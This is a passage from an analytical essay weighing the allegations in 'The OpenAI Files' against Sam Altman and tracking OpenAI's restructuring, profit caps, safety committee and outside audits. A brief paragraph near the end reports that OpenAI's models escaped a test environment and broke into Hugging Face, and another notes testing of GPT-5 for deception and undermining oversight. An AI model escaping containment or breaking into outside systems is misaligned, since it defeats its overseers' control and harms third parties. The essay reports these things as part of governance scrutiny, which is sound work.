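Sutskever and Toner weren't natural allies either. He had at one point supported removing her from the board, after she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic. He also testified that, on the weekend after the dismissal, the directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic and that Toner was the most supportive. Toner disputes his account of those talks. Their agreement about Altman's candor is more persuasive than it would be if they were friends.

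Support from employees seems to be the best evidence in Altman's favor, but their letter asking for his return shows that nearly all of them preferred him to the company's collapse, not that they found him truthful. When Toner went public in 2024, OpenAI replied that "over 95% of employees, including senior leadership" had asked for Altman's return, as quoted in *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024). Sutskever signed the letter too, and he told the court that he did it to keep the company from being destroyed. Many employees also held shares whose value depended on the company surviving, and most had never dealt with Altman as a director or a deputy does.

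Some insiders defend his character. Joshua Achiam, who publicly criticized OpenAI's subpoenas, wrote after the deposition came out that history would show Altman to be "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". It seems likely that Altman told senior colleagues inconsistent things often enough that several of them stopped trusting him. It is much harder to establish that he meant to mislead them, and he denies it.

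### The exit agreements and the Y Combinator title

Charges about documents are easier to check. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI gave departing employees a non-disparagement agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars.

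Altman admitted within a day or so that the provision on canceling equity was real. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it, that it should never have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then published corporate papers from April 2023, with Altman's signature, that gave the company broad powers over former employees' equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from them.

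The agreements are documented and admitted, but Altman's knowledge of them is disputed. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so his signature doesn't prove that his denial was false. But he did approve a power to take back his employees' earnings, either knowingly or without finding out what he was signing. Either way, the people who knew most about OpenAI's safety practices had a very large financial reason to keep quiet, and some of the charges in the Files might have surfaced years earlier without it.

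A smaller and odder charge concerns Altman's role at Y Combinator. According to the Files, he proposed becoming the incubator's chairman when he stepped down as its president in 2019, and announced the change on its website before the partners had agreed to it. Someone later deleted the announcement. The Files say that he went on "falsely listing himself as chairman" for years in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets.

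The filings support half of this charge. AltC Acquisition, a shell company that Altman set up with the financier Michael Klein to buy another business, filed to go public in March 2021. Its prospectus states that Altman "currently serves as the Chairman of the board of directors of Y Combinator". Renaissance Capital (2021), which tracks new share offerings, repeated the title in its notice, so the claim reached investors. The filing can't show that the title was false. The evidence for that is press reporting of what the partners had agreed.

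Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham wrote in 2024 that the firm hadn't fired Altman, but had asked him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI. This contradicts Sutskever's memo but doesn't settle who was chairman. If the title was wrong, it could have been a deliberate boast or an error in a biography that nobody corrected. The evidence doesn't justify the phrase "total fabrication", which Rob Wiblin used with a question mark in his widely shared digest.

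### Altman's investments

The conflict-of-interest charges don't depend on Altman having been dishonest. Among other examples, the Files report that Altman held 7.5% of Reddit and that his wealth rose by about $50 million when Reddit announced a partnership with OpenAI in 2024. He had also invested in Rain AI, a chip startup, and OpenAI signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips.

OpenAI handled the Reddit deal roughly as a conflict rule would require. Altman did gain from it, but OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that he was a shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the partnership and its independent directors had approved it. The Rain AI case looks worse, although a letter of intent is only a plan to buy.

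The largest sums came to light after the Files. On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million in 2021. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Comer wrote that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. Some employees reportedly stayed out of the Slack channel about the deal because they feared their messages would end up in court.

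Under the conflict-of-interest law for federal officials, a person with such a holding would have to stay out of the matter or get a waiver, whereas Altman proposed the deal himself. That law doesn't bind OpenAI, and the investment might have made sense for a company that needs enormous amounts of electricity. But it would also have put a much higher price on Altman's existing stake.

Comer's letter adds political pressure more than evidence, since its facts come from press reports. He set a 22 May deadline for a briefing and for documents going back to 2015 about OpenAI's conflict policies and its audit committee. The new board had assigned that committee to review the conflicts of directors and officers, including Altman, but OpenAI hadn't disclosed the details, according to the Journal. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the committee is doing its job well.

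Comer also raised testimony about OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. This is a different sort of conflict because Brockman is among the few people senior enough to challenge Altman, and part of his wealth depends on how well Altman's investments do.

Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023 that he had "no equity in OpenAI". The Files point to indirect holdings through funds run by Y Combinator and by the venture firm Sequoia. Altman confirmed the Y Combinator interest in court in 2026, according to Bloomberg, which noted that he has repeatedly denied having a *direct* stake. He can fairly say that most people wouldn't count a share of a fund as owning the company, but he didn't tell the senators that he meant only direct equity, and a candid answer would have said so.

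### Security, whistleblowers and the safety staff

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details about its technology. The company told its staff and board but not the public, who learned of the breach from The New York Times in July 2024. Executives had concluded that no customer data was involved and that the hacker had no link to a foreign government. Not disclosing the breach may have been legally defensible, but it is harder to reconcile with the company's description of its technology as a matter of national importance.

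The breach became part of a dispute over why OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024. He had sent the board a memo saying that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and he has said that the memo was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI said that his concerns didn't lead to his departure, and accused him of leaking information.

In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts made staff waive their federal right to a reward for reporting wrongdoing, and required them to get the company's consent before giving information to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. The complaint remains an allegation, although the exit agreements make it more believable.

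Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, Fortune (2024) noted reports that OpenAI had failed to give his team computing power it had promised, a claim that is easier to check than a complaint about culture. It also cautioned that Altman's direct part in the departures was unclear. OpenAI's leaders thanked Leike and set out their approach to safety in a reply that Fortune (2024) reprinted. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which gives him an interest in a rival company, though someone with his stated worries might be expected to go there.

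## The reforms the Files proposed and what became of them

The front page of *The OpenAI Files* proposes reforms under three headings, with one sentence for each. "Responsible governance" means structures that lead to careful decisions, manage risks and keep the company to its commitments. "Ethical leadership" means holding leaders to an unusually high standard and vetting them carefully for "integrity and conflicts of interest". "Shared benefits" means honoring binding commitments to distribute the benefits of AI widely.

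Much of this is too general to check, since OpenAI would presumably say that it already makes decisions carefully. The Tech Oversight Project's launch press release is more specific, calling for OpenAI to keep the profit caps, put its mission first and accept "robust oversight mechanisms". How robust the oversight is will always be a matter of opinion, but anyone can check whether the caps survived, and the company's legal documents show whether the mission still comes first. Whether a company has a procedure for vetting its leaders is also a factual question, although the front page doesn't specify who should run one or what would count as failing.

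### The profit cap

According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, the old cap of 100 times applied to Microsoft's initial $1 billion investment, which could therefore have returned up to $100 billion.

The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed the rule so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Republic World's ChatGPT digest of the Files also mentions the change. Starting at 100 times the investment in 2025, the cap would have reached about 250 times by 2030 and 620 times by 2035. After 40 years it would have been about 1,470 times its original size, allowing a $1 billion investment to return roughly $147 trillion.

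Nobody was likely to collect $147 trillion, but the annual increase would have weakened the cap long before returns reached that size. An investment growing at 20% a year would reach a fixed cap of 100 times its original value after about 25 years, but would never reach a cap that grew at the same rate. So OpenAI had already loosened its promise considerably before proposing to drop it.

The exact terms are unclear. The digest says that later investors had lower caps, of 20 times and then "single digits", but doesn't say whether the 20% increase applied to them. The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the change, noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed the details of its current caps. The restructuring removed the caps on 28 October 2025, when the original cap could hardly have risen past 120 times.

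Investors had wanted OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank could take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring failed, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. A public benefit corporation sets no limit on investors' returns, as Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) pointed out. OpenAI's *Our structure* now states that all stockholders, including the nonprofit, share proportionally in any increase in the company's value.

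The nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps and received 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. The Midas Project, quoted in *OpenAI moves to complete potentially the largest theft*, said the public was giving up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars" that it was already due.

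Whether the nonprofit lost money depends on how much OpenAI eventually earns. Suppose the old caps had limited all investors together to $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $200 billion under the caps, but a 26% share would give it $312 billion. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, compared with $2.6 trillion now. In this example, which ignores the warrant and a small stake the nonprofit already held, the caps are better for the nonprofit once payouts pass about $1.35 trillion.

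The Files focus mainly on a future in which AI does most human work and profits are enormous, which is when the caps would have mattered most. Altman seems to have expected a different future. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* interprets him as arguing that many companies will build AGI, so none will make the trillions that OpenAI once expected. Competition might well hold profits down, but if it kept them below the cap, the cap would cost investors nothing. Investors insisted on removing it, which suggests that at least some thought it might limit their returns.

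Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated the nonprofit's stake at $190 billion or more after a funding round in March 2026. That month the nonprofit said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is less than 1% of that value. A private foundation would have to distribute about 5% a year.

### Who can enforce the mission

Johnston's claim that OpenAI had a legal obligation to "every reader of this report" has some support. Encode made a similar argument in August 2025, calling everyone the "legal beneficiaries" of OpenAI's mission. The restructuring agreements also recognize that the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the public. But enforcement falls to the attorneys general, so a reader who thought OpenAI had betrayed its mission could only ask them to act.

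The original restructuring plan would have removed most of that protection. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a PBC for neglecting its public purpose, and they may have little reason to. As of May 2025, legal scholars couldn't find a case in which anyone had enforced such a purpose, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*.

The attorneys general allowed the restructuring only after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions. Their authority over OpenAI's business is now narrower because the nonprofit controls less of it, but Not For Private Gain argued that they might supervise the company more closely in practice. Senior executives must be available to meet with their offices at least quarterly, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The attorneys general can also act if OpenAI breaks a specific condition, which is easier to prove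 than a general betrayal of the mission.

### The restructuring agreements

The result looks better or worse depending on the starting point. Not For Private Gain compared it with both the old structure and OpenAI's first proposal:

| | Capped profit, 2019–2025 | Proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
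| Nonprofit's control | Manages the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints directors and can block releases |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, plus a warrant |

The Files' request to put the mission first succeeded on questions of safety and security, where the PBC's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. On everything else, they can weigh the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could easily conflict with the public's.

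The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This is a considerable formal power, but a nonpublic document from September 2024 apparently defines its scope, and OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its approval rights.

The nonprofit chooses the PBC's directors, but other shareholders can remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. A director who often put the mission ahead of returns might worry about being removed.

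The Files deserve little direct credit for these terms. OpenAI had told California's attorney general by 15 May 2025, a month before the archive appeared, that the nonprofit would stay in control. Not For Private Gain had been asking both attorneys general to intervene since April, and they obtained the conditions. The archive may have added to the pressure that summer. Its clearest contribution was its research on directors' business ties to OpenAI, which Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* cited, as Not For Private Gain did later.

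### The safety committee's first year

The best evidence that the SSC uses its power is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of a model, and that the committee's requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback from the company.

That is more than critics might have expected from a committee of part-time directors. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why, so it isn't clear whether both delays came after the restructuring. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee hasn't yet asked it to give up much.

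In September 2026, Not For Private Gain published a detailed assessment of OpenAI's compliance. Its authors work for Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, two of the groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed, so they are hardly neutral. Even so, they rated OpenAI compliant with five of the 20 conditions and presumed it compliant with eight more. They called it potentially noncompliant with three and found no outright breach. The remaining four were partly met, unclear or not yet due.

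Their strongest criticism is about who does the oversight. Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors, all except Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board. The nonprofit had no chief executive and no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the agreements require the PBC to supply the personnel and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so this may not be his whole view of the nonprofit's role, but the description is odd because the nonprofit can stop a release.

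The assessment also found OpenAI's Preparedness Framework out of date. OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025, despite saying it would review the document at least once a year. The framework didn't mention the PBC or the SSC's power under the agreements to stop a release. It also left the safeguards for models with "critical" abilities to a later update, which was supposed to come before any model reached that level. By September, OpenAI had rated its Astra model critical for cybersecurity but hadn't published the update. It had promised one in August, and had paused some work on Astra until security improved.

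In May 2026, OpenAI published a second, narrower framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. It may matter more in court than the older framework because SB 53 penalizes developers who break their own frameworks. That also gives OpenAI an incentive to put its firmer promises in the older one. There, OpenAI commits to working with outside testers, whereas in the new framework it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

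In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain questioned whether anyone had told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee about earlier warning signs. The group also cited such incidents as a reason to doubt that directors were putting the mission first. This second point seems weaker, because a company can make a serious safety mistake without putting shareholders' financial interests ahead of its mission.

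Two other conditions had deadlines of about a year. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and its first annual report on progress toward the mission was due around the same time. By early September, it had neither appointed the director nor published the report. The two directors it added in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

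### Outside assessors and auditors

OpenAI used outside testers before the Files appeared. The company has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Outside testers checked GPT-5 for deception, attempts to undermine oversight and offensive hacking ability, among other risks.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication, so the arrangement still relies partly on the company's good faith. Still, it is the closest thing so far to the "robust oversight" the Files requested.

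The federal government has also asked for auditors. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The agreement implements a voluntary White House accord signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until the end of January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before the standards are set.

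An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes beyond voluntary promises by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the law also covers OpenAI's large competitors, it suits an argument based on the dangers of AI better than a reform of OpenAI alone would.

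### Vetting leaders

The request for careful vetting has had the least visible effect. None of the 20 conditions requires anyone to assess an executive's integrity. The closest one requires annual training for directors who serve on both boards, in which the PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers cover the directors' legal duties to each.

The agreements do address conflicts of interest, by requiring OpenAI to have a conflicts policy, a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, and independent committees for audit, pay and nominations. As of September 2026, OpenAI hadn't disclosed the details of the policy or publicly confirmed that the committees existed. The PBC's board also decides for itself which outside interests could compromise a director's judgment.

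That discretion matters because Not For Private Gain counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer. Such ties don't prove that either has made a biased decision, and experienced technology executives are likely to have some. The group also counted Altman, who sits on both boards, because of his investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.
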